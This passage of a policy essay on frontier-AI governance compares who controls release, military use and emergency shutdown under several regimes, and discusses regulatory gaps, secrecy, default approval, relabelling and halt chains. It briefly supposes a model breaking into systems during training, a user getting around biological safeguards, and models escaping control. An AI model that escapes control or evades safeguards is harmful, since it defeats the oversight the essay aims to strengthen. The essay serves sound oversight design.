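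| Release | The company | The NSA until the deadline, then the company | Nobody | The member states, by a procedure they have yet to agree |
| Military use | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | The president, through the defence secretary | Nobody until the members agree |
| Emergency halt | The company; nobody in government under the order | The company; nobody in government once the deadline passes | The board and the military, each for its own copy; only the president for both | The body's managers; nobody outside it |

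Under voluntary testing, the company alone decides whether the break-in should interrupt training. If it later offers the model to the NSA, the agency will probably notice the hacking ability, but the order provides no test for biology. The company can release the model anyway. When the user gets around the biological safeguards, the company must decide whether to withdraw a product its customers are paying for. Officials might try export controls again, but those are poorly suited to stopping an amateur in Ohio.

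A compulsory review with a deadline would also cover the biological danger. But suppose the NSA has to borrow biologists from another department, and they need 70 days. The review can last at most 60 days, so the company can release the model on day 61, before the biologists finish. The later discovery may not trigger a new review either, because the user changed the wording of a request, not the model.

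The civilian project handles the break-in best, because its board can stop training and doesn't need the revenue. Its problems start when it gives the air force a copy of the model. The air force retrains that copy for its own purposes, so the board's test results no longer apply to it. If scientists discover the biological weakness in the project's copy, the board can shut that copy down but not the air force's. Hospitals also ask to use the model for drug research, and the law gives no one the authority to approve or refuse.

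An international body would keep the model away from competing companies, but its own managers would investigate the break-in. When one member's air force asked for the model, the other members might refuse, or they might discover that the host country had already given its own forces access. If a company got the same abilities from a model below the threshold, national law would apply, and in the United States that would mean voluntary testing.

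### A phase without an owner

Nobody in the civilian project is in charge of releasing the model because the project's designers expected only the government to use it. A designer can find a gap like this by asking each agency separately who would decide and seeing whether the agencies name one another.

American financial regulation had gaps like this before the 2008 crisis. Five federal agencies supervised different kinds of institution, but some large financial firms that weren't banks escaped supervision, and no agency was responsible for guarding against dangers to the system as a whole. In 2010 Congress created a council of regulators, chaired by the treasury secretary, which could place such firms under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

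A law on AI could similarly give one body authority over any phase or hazard that the law assigns to no one else. That body's power would be broad and vague, so companies would challenge it and rival agencies would resent it. The body might also stop using the power. The financial council put four firms under the Federal Reserve's supervision, but by the end of 2018 a court had released one and the council itself had released the rest.

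### Findings lost to secrecy

The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects reviews under Executive Order 14409 to operate as a classified intelligence function, without public rulemaking. Classification would protect the details of the tests, but it could also keep a finding from someone who needs it, such as an official deciding whether a pathogen laboratory may connect a reviewed model to its network.

One agency can fail to pass information to another even when both work for the same government. In March 2000 the CIA learned that Nawaf al-Hazmi, whom it linked to al-Qaeda, had flown to Los Angeles two months earlier. It didn't have him watchlisted until August 2001, less than three weeks before he helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

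A designer can test for this fault by picking one likely finding, listing everyone who would have to act on it, and checking whether each of them could lawfully receive it in time. The designer can fix the fault by ensuring that each body that decides later has at least one official with the necessary clearance, and by requiring the tester to write an unclassified warning within a few days. For example, the tester could warn hospitals not to connect a model to their networks but leave out which flaws it can exploit. Adversaries would still learn something about the model from even a short warning, and security clearances take months and cost money.

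### Approval by default

If developers can release a model once a review deadline passes, they have an incentive to submit it when the agency is too busy to finish. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticised a proposed framework on these grounds in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under the framework, CAISI would evaluate every frontier model before release, but it couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it didn't finish in time. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up.

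If a reviewer would catch 80% of dangerous models by completing every review, but completes only 70% of its reviews, it catches 56%. The true figure could be lower, because the most complicated models are likely to take longest to review and may also be the most dangerous. A budget that covers only an average month's reviews is therefore a warning sign, especially when several companies tend to release models within weeks of one another.

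One fix is to pass the decision to a named senior official if the agency hasn't finished its review by the deadline. The official would have to sign an approval or a refusal and give reasons, so the company would still get an answer. But the official would know little more than the unfinished review had found, and might refuse simply to avoid blame.

### Relabelling to choose a regulator

In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, changed its type of bank charter, which moved it to a different federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. That office had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide nearly collapsed within months, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office. Freeman and Rossi describe reports that other banks turned to sympathetic regulators to counter a stricter one during the same financial crisis.

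An AI developer has even more labels to choose from. It could call a model military to avoid civilian rules, or call it a research model with no planned release. It could divide the model into several smaller ones that work together, or submit a weakened version and restore its abilities later. A designer should be suspicious when a model changes category but its weights, staff and customers stay the same, or when many developers stop just below a threshold.

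A draft bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) would make some of these tricks harder. It would create an AI Risk Board and define frontier models to include systems that combine several models, as well as any model that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities. But someone could modify almost any capable model to do harm, so the board might have to examine hundreds of harmless models or decide informally which ones to ignore.

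Governments can relabel models too. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 gives officials some freedom to widen or narrow their review without telling the public. An administration could use this freedom to spare a favoured company from review. Requiring the first regulator to keep responsibility until another accepts it in writing, with a copy of each transfer going to Congress, would partly fix this. It would also slow honest changes of use, such as a hospital adopting a tool the army developed.

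### A halt nobody may order

To stop a model, a monitor has to raise an alert, someone has to read it, that person has to reach somebody with authority, and that somebody has to act. If each of these four steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only 66% of the time. Landau's duplicates, applied here as two people at each step, either of whom can do the job, raise the figure to 96%, provided that a shared fault, such as a broken telephone, doesn't stop both.

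The chain fails completely if nobody at the end of it has the power to stop the work. A law that requires incident reports can hide this gap by making it look as though someone is in charge. Under the FRONTIER Act, as summarized by Representative Trahan's office in July (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would receive reports of stolen weights and models that had escaped control, but receiving a report doesn't by itself give an official the power to stop a training run. Reports may also be slow to arrive. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

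The best way to find this fault is an unannounced drill at night. Someone raises a realistic alert, and an observer measures how long it takes until someone with both the legal power and the technical means could stop the model. If staff spend that time asking whose decision it is, the power to halt the model does not work in practice.

Naming a duty officer, with a deputy, who can order a short stop would close this gap. Hastings-Woodhouse would give technical staff a similar power. This would lead to more false alarms. During training, a mistaken halt mostly wastes computing time. But if pilots are relying on the model in the air, a mistaken halt could kill them, so the armed forces would have to pay for a substitute system and practise switching to it.
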